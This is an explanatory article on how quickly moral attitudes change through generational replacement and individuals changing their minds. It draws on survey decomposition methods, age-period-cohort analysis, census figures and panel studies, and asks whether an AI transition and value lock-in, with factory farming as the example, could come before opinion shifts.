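# How fast moral views change across generations, and whether an AI transition could come first

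## What does it mean for moral change to be slower than an AI transition?

Moral change is a lasting shift in what a population holds to be right or wrong, and it usually takes decades. Social theorists have argued about its pace since the nineteenth century, largely by asking how much of it depends on younger people replacing older people who die. If AI transforms the economy and political institutions within a few years, the moral views people hold then may shape what follows, even views that would have faded given more time.

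Factory farming is one case where an AI transition could come before moral views change. *A pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that enough time could overcome the obstacles to ending factory farming, but argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will cut that time short. Much longer lives could slow the change further, because people who remember "real" meat from childhood would remain alive instead of being replaced by a generation raised on meat grown from cells.

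A few years leaves little time for moral views to change. In *Moving a Mountain*, the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld (2017) compared hundreds of attitude questions that two long-running American surveys had repeated over at least ten years. None moved further and faster than same-sex marriage. The share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. That is about 1.7 percentage points a year, or 2.5 a year counting only from 2008, when support was 39%. At those rates, support would rise by 8 to 13 points during a five-year transition. Most attitudes move far less. For example, support for legal abortion for a poor woman who cannot afford more children went from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016.

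Technology can also end a practice without a change in moral views. Open Philanthropy's *Not inevitable, not impossible* points out that cars freed horses from work, and AI might do something similar for chickens by making a better and cheaper protein. Or it might make factory farms more efficient and help them spread, as technology has done so far. So a fast transition could keep a practice in place or end it, and the speed of moral change is only one of the factors that determine which.

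### Two ways for a population to change its mind

A population's moral views can shift without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views become adults. This is called cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. For example, suppose six of the ten adults in a family think it acceptable to smack a child. If the great-grandfather, one of the six, dies and a great-granddaughter who thinks smacking is wrong turns eighteen, five of the ten adults now approve.

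Then an aunt who smacked her own children watches her son raise his without it, and comes to think that she was wrong. Four in ten now approve. This is intracohort change: the average view within a cohort shifts over time, mostly because its members think again. (Mostly, because a cohort's average can also drift if people with one view emigrate or die sooner than the rest.)

Births and deaths set the pace of cohort replacement, which Rosenfeld calls inherently slow. Intracohort change has no comparable limit, so a whole population could in principle revise a view in one year and reverse it the next. The first thing to find out about a trend is therefore how much of it came from each process, and there are statistical methods for separating the two.

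### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that people of 70 disapprove of something that people of 25 accept. If the gap comes from when the two groups were born, which is a cohort effect, approval will rise as the 25-year-olds grow older. But the gap could instead be an age effect, caused by growing older. In that case, today's young will also disapprove by the time they are 70, and the average will stay the same.

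Pew Research Center's *The Whys and Hows of Generations Research* (2015) describes age as marking both a person's place in the life cycle and their membership of a cohort. Within a single survey the two coincide perfectly, so no analysis of that survey can separate their effects. Pew's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* explains that researchers need many years of data to do so.

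A period effect is a change that events cause in people of all ages at once. Rosenfeld found that from 1992 American opinion grew more favourable to gay rights in every birth cohort, a pattern that neither deaths nor ageing can produce. Period effects can be very fast when the subject people are judging changes. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, faster than any change in the record on same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld's comparison deliberately favoured questions whose subject stayed the same, unlike the war. An AI transition would change the subject of many moral questions, so rates of change from calmer decades may be a poor guide to it.

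### Mannheim and Ryder on generations

The classic explanation of why birth year should matter to a person's morals comes from the sociologist Karl Mannheim's *The Problem of Generations* (1928). Mannheim held that early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", and that later experiences take their meaning from it, whether they confirm or contradict it. Even someone who spends a lifetime rejecting the outlook of their youth is still responding to it. In Mannheim's account, real questioning starts at about 17, when a young person begins to experiment with life. As a rough sign of when the foundations set, he cited a linguist's claim that a person's spoken dialect stops changing at about 25. An adult who moves abroad will deliberately change some habits, but will rarely adapt as thoroughly as a child does.

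Each new cohort therefore meets the existing culture with what Mannheim called "fresh contact". The young have no stake in their elders' battles and may not even recognise the opponent. Mannheim imagined a society in which a single generation lives for ever, with no new generations after it. Any basic attitude established there would probably perpetuate itself, and people could make up for the lack of newcomers only by learning to forget and being able to start afresh at any time. Auguste Comte had similarly conjectured in the nineteenth century that progress would slow if people lived longer and speed up if they died sooner, because lifespan affects how long the old hold back change.

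Mannheim's theory is less rigid than this outline suggests. People born in the same year form a generation only if they also live through the same events, which young Germans and young Chinese of 1800 did not. A generation can also split. After 1800, some German youth responded to the upheavals with romantic conservatism and others with liberal rationalism. Mannheim also thought that the young influence the old, and that older people become more receptive to them as social change speeds up, sometimes adapting better than the middle-aged. If that is right, a rapid AI transition might loosen settled views. But Mannheim based these claims on history and introspection and did not measure any of them.

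The demographer Norman Ryder (1965), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, turned these ideas into a programme for population research. Ryder called the constant replacement of a society's members through birth and death "demographic metabolism". He argued that because individuals have limited flexibility, society gets much of its flexibility from new people, and a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond". Wolfgang Lutz (2012), in *Demographic Metabolism*, builds on Ryder's work but rejects that conclusion, arguing that a society could change without turnover if adults kept learning throughout life. Lutz adds that how much they do so varies by characteristic and is an empirical question.

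Researchers still disagree about whether adults change their views lastingly. On the settled dispositions model, views form by early adulthood and later departures from them fade. On the active updating model, adults revise their views and the revisions last. Short-running surveys that re-interview the same people have tended to favour the settled dispositions model. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running surveys of this kind to argue that some change also follows major life events. The dispute is central for a society facing a short deadline, because if the settled dispositions model is broadly right, moral change has to come mostly from younger generations replacing older ones, which cannot be sped up.

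### Attitudes, practices, and what law and industry permit

So far "moral change" has meant a change in what people tell interviewers. But what people say, what they do, and what law and industry allow often change at different speeds.

*A pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change* notes that large majorities agree in polls that factory farming is bad, yet it continues. Attitudes here are well ahead of practice. Industry can also change before individual shoppers do, as it has with eggs. By August 2025, 47% of American hens and 62% of hens in the European Union lived outside cages, according to Open Philanthropy, which funds work on farm animal welfare and credits the shift to company pledges and new laws. A customer who has never thought about hens will buy cage-free eggs if the shop stocks no other kind. Lawmakers can also act against a change before most people have considered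 the question. Seven American states have banned meat grown from cells, which hardly anyone can buy yet.

The law on same-sex marriage trailed public opinion in some places and led it in others. In 2008, when 39% of American adults were in favour, only Massachusetts and Connecticut allowed it, and supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. The Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015.

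Mannheim expected behaviour to change before attitudes. In his account, conditions change, people adjust their behaviour without noticing, and they start to reflect and argue only when the adjustment fails. If he was right even some of the time, polls will miss the early stages of a moral change.

The word "complete" needs a separate meaning for each of the three:

- For attitudes, the low bar is a stable majority. The high bar is near-consensus, with few people in any cohort still holding the old view. American opinion on same-sex marriage had cleared the low bar by 2016 and was a long way from the high one. Where replacement does all the work, the high bar means waiting for almost everyone who grew up with the old view to die.
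- For a practice, completion means that it has stopped or shrunk to a remnant. The count is of acts, or animals, and opinions do not enter into it.
- For law and industry, completion means that the new rule is in force, that no serious campaign to reverse it remains, and that firms no longer have money tied up in the old way of doing things.

The endpoint of moral change is also ambiguous for animals, because people who want change want different amounts of it. Some want to end cages, some want to end factory farming, and some want people to stop eating animals altogether. These changes would probably come many decades apart, so a prediction that moral change "will not finish in time" can't be checked unless it specifies which one it means.

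### AI transition, lock-in and radical life extension

An AI transition is the period in which AI that can do most human intellectual work transforms the economy and institutions. Forecasts of its timing differ, and some observers doubt that it is close. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, for example, predicts that cautious regulation will sharply curtail AI. The time available for moral change runs from today to the end of the transition, so a three-year transition that starts in thirty years leaves thirty-three years.

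Moral change is slower than an AI transition if, by the chosen measure, it is still incomplete when the transition ends. By itself, this would mean only that the change is completed later, in a world the transition has altered. For the delay to become permanent, something has to stop the change from continuing after the transition.

Lock-in is a state in which some value, institution or practice becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in?* gives several definitions, including a broad one that covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. It also includes a narrower case, described by the physicist Jess Riedel, in which a single AI with unchanging values is the highest authority in the world. Under the broad definition, a single practice could lock in without any world ruler. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* warns of such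 a case, in which animals left out of consideration during a major economic transition may stay excluded far into the future.

Advanced AI might bring about radical life extension, technology that lets people live far beyond the present maximum, perhaps with no fixed limit. This would remove the deaths on which cohort replacement depends. In Cato Unbound's *Ageless Mortals* (2007), Diana Schaub feared a "sclerotic society" of ageless citizens and asked whether a thousand-year lifespan might also mean a thousand years of a ruler like Stalin.

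### Why same-sex marriage and animals

Same-sex marriage is the best-measured case of fast moral change. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults, have asked about it since 1988 and about same-sex relations since 1973. Other pollsters' figures agree closely. Between 1996 and 2012, opposition fell by 22 points in both Gallup's and Pew's polling. *Discourse of Generations* treats this pace as a sign that generational replacement was not the only cause. The case shows roughly how fast moral opinion has moved under favourable conditions, but it is a bad basis for predicting the next change because researchers single it out for being exceptional.

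Attitudes to animals have changed slowly and incompletely, and they are the case in which people most often raise the worry that an AI transition could come first. Two differences limit the comparison with same-sex marriage. According to Rosenfeld, many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage after a friend or relative came out to them, and animals can't persuade people in this way. Allowing same-sex couples to marry also required very little change from everyone else, whereas ending factory farming would change what most people eat.

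The term "moral change" does not imply improvement. Ryder wrote that turnover makes change possible but does not guarantee that it will be beneficial, and Mannheim thought it false that the young are progressive and the old conservative. When Mannheim wrote, a nationalist younger generation in France had recently displaced the liberal cosmopolitanism of its elders, and old liberals in Germany stood to the left of many student associations. The question of speed therefore arises whatever one's values are. A person who believes that eating animals is wrong may fear that AI will entrench the practice before opinion turns against it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with it, and regards the animal movement as a passing error, may fear that a transition will come while that error is at its height and make it permanent.

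## How is generational replacement measured, and how fast can it go?

Researchers can separate cohort replacement from intracohort change without following the same people over time. They need answers to the same survey question from new samples of people over many years, along with each person's year of birth. One widely used method is linear decomposition, which the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published in 1989.

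### Linear decomposition, step by step

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied the method to answers from nearly 40,000 Americans. It has four steps:

1. Score each answer 1 for approval and 0 for anything else, so that the average score is the share of people who approve.
2. Fit a regression. Here that means finding the straight-line formula that best predicts a person's score from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth.
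3. Multiply the survey-year coefficient by the number of years between the first survey and the last. The result is intracohort change.
4. Multiply the birth-year coefficient by the shift in the average birth year between the first survey and the last. The result is cohort replacement.

The survey-year coefficient compares people with the same birth year who answered one year apart, so it measures how much a cohort's views change in a year. The birth-year coefficient compares people born one year apart who answered in the same year.

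In an invented example, approval of some practice rises from 30% in 2000 to 50% in 2020. The regression gives a coefficient of 0.6 percentage points for each survey year and 0.5 points for each birth year. Intracohort change is 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. The average adult in the 2000 survey is 45 and was born in 1955, while the average adult in the 2020 survey is 47 and was born in 1973. The average birth year moves by 18 years, so cohort replacement is 0.5 × 18, or 9 points.

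These two parts add up to 21 points, but approval rose by only 20. Such mismatches are normal because the regression fits one trend to all the surveys in the series, while the observed change is the last reading minus the first, and either of those can be unusually high or low. For 1973 to 1991, for example, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated 4.8 points of cohort replacement and −4.6 points of intracohort change, a net rise of 0.2 points. The observed rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships was larger, at 3.5 points, because the series began at its lowest reading.

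The choice of start and end years also affects the results, so Kranjac and Wagmiller repeated the analysis for three shorter periods, though they concede that any cut-off is arbitrary.

A further weakness is that attitudes often don't move in straight lines. Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, warns researchers to use a linear model "with caution, if at all". For example, rejection of traditional gender roles grew from one American cohort to the next among people born between 1900 and the mid-1960s, then stalled. A single birth-year coefficient would spread that rise evenly across all cohorts, including the youngest, who barely differ from one another.

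Hout avoided the problem by estimating a separate level for each survey year and for each narrow band of birth years. Differences between cohorts were larger than differences between survey years for 69% of the 276 variables. Hout was measuring how much of the variation in people's answers is associated with birth year, and cohorts can differ a lot without moving the average in any direction. The result therefore does not mean that replacement caused 69% of the change in American attitudes.

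### Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

Linear decomposition leaves out age, and adding it would not work because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. Davis (1976) called this a "tricky interlock" and gave the example of someone born in 1900 who answers a survey in 1960 and must be 60. Once the formula contains survey year and birth year, age adds no new information, so it cannot have a separate coefficient in the regression.

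Age still affects the results. Suppose that approval really depends on all three, with *a* for the effect of each year of age, *p* for each calendar year and *c* for each later year of birth:

approval = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Replacing age with "survey year − birth year" and collecting the terms gives:

approval = (*p* + *a*) × survey year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

The survey-year coefficient, which is used to calculate intracohort change, is the period effect plus the age effect. The birth-year coefficient, which is used to calculate cohort replacement, is the cohort effect minus the age effect.

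Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, explain that this problem has no purely statistical solution. Anyone can add a number to the age and cohort effects, subtract the same number from the period effect, and get exactly the same predictions. The invented coefficients above, 0.6 and 0.5, fit each of these accounts equally well:

| Account | Age effect (points per year) | Period effect | Cohort effect |
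|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing makes no difference | 0 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| People become less approving as they age | −0.5 | +1.1 | 0 |
| People become more approving as they age | +0.6 | 0 | +1.1 |

The choice between them affects what we should expect if events stop pushing opinion in either direction. If ageing makes no difference, approval will keep rising by about half a point a year as new cohorts replace old ones. If people become less approving as they age, replacement won't raise approval, because the 9 points that the method attributed to it came from changes that every generation goes through as it ages.

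Separating the three effects requires long-running data, but such data are not enough. Fosse and Winship point out that even interviewing the same people for decades does not separate them, because those people age one year with every calendar year.

The problem affects only straight-line trends, so a sudden jump in approval in every cohort at once still shows up as a period effect. For straight-line trends, plausible assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects. In the invented example, if a researcher assumes that ageing does not make people more approving and that newer cohorts are not less approving than older ones, the period effect must be between 0.6 and 1.1 points a year.

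Ryder thought that trying to separate the contributions of age, period and cohort was "a question without an answer" and a waste of time. Ryder proposed instead describing how each cohort changes as it ages and then comparing cohorts. In all three accounts of the invented example, 30-year-olds in any year are 1.1 points more approving than 30-year-olds were the year before. Fosse and Winship (2023) developed Ryder's proposal into a formal method in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*. They also found that a regression on survey year and birth year alone, which linear decomposition uses, does not adequately capture the comparisons Ryder proposed.

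Linear decomposition is still useful as an accounting of attitude change. Its estimate of cohort replacement is most reliable when there is separate evidence that aging has little effect on the attitude.

### A speed limit for cohort replacement

Generational replacement can change a population's views only as fast as new adults replace old ones, however researchers divide up past trends. Suppose everyone dies at 78, all birth-year cohorts are the same size, and nobody's views change after 18. There are then 60 cohorts of adults. Each year the oldest cohort dies and a new one turns 18, so one-sixtieth of the adult population, or about 1.7%, is new.

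Suppose that from year 0 onwards everyone who turns 18 holds a new moral view, and no older adult does. After *t* years, the share of adults who hold it is *t*/60. That is 5% after 3 years, 17% after 10, 50% after 30 and 95% after 57.

Real cohorts are rarely unanimous, so replacement shifts average opinion much more slowly. Suppose that 40% of people in the old cohorts approve of something and 58% in the new ones do, a gap of 18 points. After 3 years, 5% of adults come from the new cohorts, so average approval has risen by 5% of 18 points, or 0.9 points, from 40% to 40.9%. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, could not detect a change that small.

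In general, the yearly change in average approval equals the share of adults who turned 18 that year, multiplied by the gap in approval between them and the people who died. This holds even when older cohorts differ among themselves. If approval climbs steadily from 20% in the oldest cohort to 80% in the youngest, the gap is 60 points and the average rises by about 1 point a year.

The gap in opinion between new adults and the people who die can't exceed 100 points, so replacement alone can't move average opinion by more than about 1.7 points a year. When opinion moves faster than that, some people must have changed their minds. Hout reports that American support for legalising marijuana rose 29 points between 2006 and 2018, from 36% to 65%. Replacement could have supplied at most 20 of those points, even if every new adult had been in favour and everyone who died had been against. Support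 for same-sex marriage rose 2.5 points a year from 2008, also too fast for replacement alone to explain.

The limit assumes that people enter the adult population only by turning 18 and leave it only by dying in old age. Mass migration, or a war or epidemic that killed many people with one view, could change the average faster.

### How well the model fits the United States

The model's assumptions are crude, but it matches the American population closely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) make it possible to count how many adults had turned 18 within any given number of years before July 2024:

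| Years | Share of adults who are new, in the model | Share of American adults who had turned 18 in that time | Rise in average approval with an 18-point gap, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 16.7% | 16.8% | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 6.0 points |
| 30 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 9.0 points |
| 60 | 100% | 93.4% | 18.0 points |

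The model is least accurate toward the end of replacement, because many people live past 78. About 17.5 million Americans, nearly 7% of adults, were 78 or older in July 2024. Replacement therefore takes longer to produce near-consensus than the model predicts.

The number of people who turn 18 each year provides a second check on the model. About 4.5 million Americans were 17 in July 2024 and turned 18 over the following year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) counted 269.8 million adults in July 2025, so these 18-year-olds made up 1.7% of adults, the same share as in the model.

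Deaths were lower than in the model. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3.09 million deaths in 2025. All but about 30,000 were adults, so roughly 1.1% of adults died. New adults outnumbered adult deaths by about 1.5 million, and the adult population grew.

This hardly affects how fast average opinion moves in the short run. If the same flows continued for 3 years, about 13.6 million new adults would join a population of about 274 million, again 5%. But the number of people who hold the old view would fall more slowly than their share, because more than 96% of the original adults would still be alive after those 3 years.

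Deaths are low partly because the large cohorts born after the Second World War are only now reaching the ages at which most people die. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 2.8 million Americans aged 77 in July 2024 but only 1.9 million aged 78. The yearly risk of death is 1.7% at ages 65–74 and 12.8% at 85 and over, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Deaths will probably increase as these cohorts age, speeding up replacement for a time.

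Some deaths don't advance generational replacement. In 2025, 23% of the Americans who died were under 65, and many of them would have belonged to newer cohorts. In the model, everyone dies at the same age, so it leaves out this effect.

### Why ageing and low birth rates slow replacement

When people have fewer children, fewer new adults arrive each year to shift average opinion. In July 2024, the United States had 4.48 million 18-year-olds and 3.62 million babies under one, 19% fewer. Leaving migration aside, those babies will add about 1.4% to an adult population of today's size when they turn 18 in 2042. The maximum shift in opinion from replacement would then fall from about 1.7 points a year to 1.4.

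The slowdown is gradual. Americans who were 15, 16 or 17 in 2024 belong to fairly large cohorts, so they will still make up about 5% of adults once they have all turned 18. The difference is clearer over a longer period. All 73 million Americans who were under 18 in July 2024 will be adults by 2042. If the adult population stays the same size, they will make up about 27% of it, compared with 30% in the model after 18 years. If it grows, their share will be lower.

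Longer lives also slow replacement by keeping older cohorts in the population longer. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 year between 2023 and 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics (2026), and death rates fell again in every age group in 2025. Gains this small slow replacement only slightly. If adult life lasted 65 years instead of 60, new cohorts would make up 46% of adults after 30 years instead of 50%, and if nobody died, the old cohorts would never leave.

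Firebaugh's method captures ageing through the average birth year. If a population's age structure stays the same, its average birth year moves forward by one year every year. In an ageing population it moves more slowly, which is why it advanced by only 18 years in the invented 20-year example. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Women Still Outnumbered Men Among the Oldest, but Gap is Narrowing* (2026) gives a median American age of 35.6 in 2001 and 39.4 in 2025, so the median American's birth year moved forward by only about 20 years in 24 years. As a rough guide, then, a given difference between cohorts changed the average view about a sixth more slowly than it would have without ageing.

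The U.S. population is still aging. Between April 2020 and July 2025, the number of Americans aged 65 and over grew by 16.2% while the number under 18 fell by 2.4%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). The Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative (2026) reports a Census Bureau projection that the share aged 65 and over will rise from 18.9% in 2025 to 23.4% by 2060. The United States will still be younger than nearly half the world's countries in 2060, so replacement may be slower in much of the world than it is there.

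## Do adults change their moral views, or are views settled in youth?

Linear decomposition compares averages, so it cannot show whether any one person changed their mind. If approval in a cohort stays at 50% for twenty years, perhaps nobody did, or perhaps a tenth of the cohort came to approve while another tenth came to disapprove. To find out, researchers use panel surveys, in which they interview the same people several times. Lasting changes are still hard to identify, because people also change their answers when they misread the question, pick the wrong option, or have that morning's news in mind.

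### Two models and a third interview

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) wrote the two rival accounts of adult opinion as simple formulas. One example is a General Social Survey question on whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. The four possible answers can be scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

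On the active updating model, a person starts from their last answer and adds whatever has influenced them since:

this answer = last answer + new influence, or *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so it lasts. On the settled dispositions model, a person has a baseline, *U*, that formed before the survey began:

this answer = fixed baseline + temporary influence, or *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

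In the settled-disposition model, an influence changes one answer but has no lasting effect. Neither model limits the size of these influences, so someone with a settled disposition can still give very different answers from one interview to the next.

Researchers need at least three interviews with the same person to distinguish the models. A person who answers 4 in 2006 and 2 in 2008 may have changed their mind, or may have given one or two unusual answers. The models predict different answers in a third interview in 2010. If people update their views, the best guess is the latest answer, 2, and the 2006 answer doesn't improve that guess. If people's views are settled, the two earlier answers are equally good evidence of their baseline, so the best guess is the average, 3.

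Kiley and Vaisey combined both predictions in one formula:

predicted *y*₃ = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × *y*₂ + (1 − *φ*) × *y*₁]

The important number is *φ* (phi), the weight on the more recent answer. A value of 0.5 means both earlier answers count equally, as the settled dispositions model predicts, and values closer to 1 indicate lasting change. *β* measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and *α* is a constant that allows the average answer to rise or fall.

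### Four years of answers from the same Americans

Kiley and Vaisey applied the formula to 183 General Social Survey items from 2006 to 2014, using three panels that each interviewed people three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 items, about 40%. For most items, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6. If *φ* is 0.6 and we ignore *α* and *β*, the formula predicts that the person who went from 4 to 2 will answer 2.8 next, which is much closer to the settled prediction than to the updating one.

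One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Its *φ* was 0.62, higher than for at least three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would give the new answer again at the third interview by chance. In fact 147 did, and the 18 extra people are less than 1% of the sample.

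By this method, lasting change involved under 1% of the sample for most items and never more than 5%. But the surplus over chance understates how many people changed their minds. Suppose 37 of the 257 had changed for good and the other 220 were equally likely to keep the new answer or go back. We would then expect 37 + 110 = 147 people to keep it, which is the number observed. That would mean 1.6% of the sample changed their minds, about twice the share that the surplus suggests. The figures for other items may be too low by a similar factor.

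Small shares like these can still shift average opinion. If 1% of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, the average would move by 0.5 points a year. Cohort replacement moves it by 0.3 points a year when new cohorts differ from old ones by 18 points. But changes in opposite directions cancel out, and *φ* does not measure which way people moved.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) returned to the problem with a different statistical method, which uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They describe the data as more than 500 questions, but these are the same 183 items, analysed separately in each panel. Someone who changes their mind once and for good may give a first or last answer that differs from the other two, but not a middle one. If people are settled, the differing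 answer is equally likely to come at any of the three interviews.

The settled dispositions model did better in 71% of the 536 sets of answers and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Settled dispositions did better in all three panels for 69 items, and active updating for only three: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. None of these three is a moral view.

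These findings are less certain than the totals suggest. Another 58 items favoured each model in at least one panel, and Vaisey and Kiley note that adding or removing a few respondents can change the result. Analysing each panel separately also makes rare changes harder to detect.

### Why longer panels find more change

Four years is a short part of an adult life. Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* used longer-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. Lersch tested a third model, in which each person starts at their own level and then moves steadily up or down, with temporary fluctuations.

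*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, compares these results with the earlier ones. Lersch's model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the strict active updating model for none. So most measures showed some lasting change, but it was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. That is equivalent to 3.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly.

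At that rate, a person would move by less than 0.03 standard deviations during a four-year panel. In Edelmann and colleagues' data, temporary fluctuations and errors typically made up between 22% and 37% of the variation in answers, which amounts to swings of about half a standard deviation. These swings are nearly twenty times the size of the drift, so the drift is hard to detect in a short panel. In a longer panel, the drift accumulates while the fluctuations stay the same size. Edelmann and colleagues confirmed this by repeating their analysis without the last interview. With few exceptions, the same question showed less lasting change over the shorter period.

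The other source of disagreement is what researchers count. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on 108 of their 183 items, or 59%, and Lersch's model fit best for 69% of measures. These results are fairly close, but Kiley and Vaisey emphasised how little each item changed, while Lersch emphasised how many items changed at all.

Edelmann and colleagues tried to measure how much adults change their views. They divided the variation in people's answers into lasting differences between people, steady change within people during the panel, and everything else. They then calculated steady change as a share of the first two parts combined. Across 609 items from seven panels, the median share was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. In the General Social Survey, the share was smaller among college graduates than among others for more than 80% of items.

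They infer that changes in average opinion probably come mostly from cohort replacement. That conclusion needs more support, because the share of variation a change explains is a poor guide to how fast average opinion is moving. Suppose support for something rises from 45% to 55% during a four-year panel because everyone becomes 10 points more likely to approve. That is as fast as support for same-sex marriage rose after 2008, yet it would explain less than 1% of the variation in yes-or-no answers, because the population is split roughly in half throughout. Likewise, in the General Social Survey, change within people accounted for only 5% of the lasting variation on same-sex marriage and 3% on legalising marijuana, although national opinion on both was moving quickly.

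It is also uncertain why adults' views drift. Lersch's explanation is that events such as marriage or a new job bring new experiences and new people into someone's life. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested this on 40 measures of political belief from four long-running panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The study compared how answers changed among people who married, had a first child, saw a marriage end, started a first job, became unemployed or retired with how they changed over the same period among people who did not go through that event. None of the six events had a substantive effect. This doesn't contradict Lersch's finding of lasting change, but it casts doubt on ordinary life events as the cause, at least for political views.

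### Older adults

If views settle in early adulthood, lasting change should occur mostly among the young. Kiley and Vaisey found only partial support for this. Of the 108 questions that showed some lasting change, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. People under about 30 changed more on 14 of those 22, including whether most people can be trusted and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die. On these two questions, there was no evidence of lasting change after 30.

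Older people updated their views more on the other eight, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view on such questions until they have to face them. The remaining 86 items showed no consistent difference by age. Many views also seem to settle before 18, too early for a survey of adults to record.

*Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) challenged the stereotype that people become rigid or conservative as they grow old. The study used General Social Survey answers from 46,510 Americans between 1972 and 2004, and found that more people had moved in a liberal direction than in a conservative one, according to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*. However, The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that older Americans, like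 younger ones, had become more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. Older people had started from much more conservative views, so as a group they were still less liberal than the under-40s.

The survey drew a new sample each time, so it tracked cohorts rather than individuals. It shows that the average view of older cohorts can change, but not that ageing makes people more liberal, because the cause may have been a period effect. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that old people cannot change their views, which matters for predictions about societies where people live much longer.

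It is also compatible with Kiley and Vaisey's results. A drift too slow to detect over four years can be substantial after thirty, and their method excludes any change that the whole population shares.

*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes more recent research, which found that broad values, such as the importance of excitement or pleasure, shift predictably over a lifetime. This adds little to the dispute over moral views, because a person's general values can change with age while their judgement on a particular moral question stays the same.

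### Replacement, changed minds and the case of marijuana

A simpler approach is to measure how much of a long-run trend took place within cohorts. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* did this for eight General Social Survey questions, using data from 1972 to about 2019. On six of them, cohort replacement contributed more than people changing their minds. Averaged across the questions, its effect was about twice as large.

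The clearest example was opinion on whether public libraries should ban communist books. In 1972, 42% of Americans supported a ban, including 55% of those born before 1928 and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 support had fallen to a quarter of Americans, yet opinion within each of these cohorts had barely moved. People born before 1928 had fallen from 49% of respondents to none, while millennials, who strongly opposed a ban, had risen from none to 36%.

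The two exceptions were same-sex marriage and marijuana. The Economist's finding on marijuana contradicts Kiley and Vaisey, who found that adults updated their views only weakly and concluded that generational replacement was the main cause of recent change. The Economist's finding looks more plausible, because support for legalisation rose too fast between 2006 and 2018 for replacement alone to explain.

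The most likely reason for the disagreement is a limit that Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge in their method. Suppose everyone becomes five points more likely to favour legalisation between each interview and the next. A person's first and second answers would still predict equally well how favourable they will be, relative to other people, at the third interview. So *φ* stays at 0.5, as if nobody had updated, and the whole rise is included in the constant *α*. The Economist's method would count the same rise as changed minds. The periods also differ, since Kiley and Vaisey's data end in 2014. When Vaisey and Kiley analysed the panels separately in 2021, they did find updating on marijuana in at least one of them.

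*φ* is therefore better evidence about whether individuals' views change relative to one another than about whether a whole population's views are changing. A low value does not rule out a rapid shift in the same direction among most people.

### Issues on which adults change their minds

Updating was strongest where the thing people were judging had changed. Kiley and Vaisey's highest *φ* was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, when a new president took office between the first and second interviews, but 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, which had one president throughout. After the change of president, the question referred to a different administration, so people could change their answers without revising any principle. Updating was also relatively high on questions about public spending and personal finances, in a period that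 included a deep recession.

Changes also tended to last when something outside the person helped maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and those friends make it easier to keep going. Kiley and Vaisey found more updating on church attendance than on many private beliefs, and more on which party people supported than on how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. A change in moral views may also be more likely to last if it comes with a new habit or new friends.

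A third group consists of issues that get intense public attention while political leaders are changing their positions. Gay rights is an example, and all six items on it showed updating.

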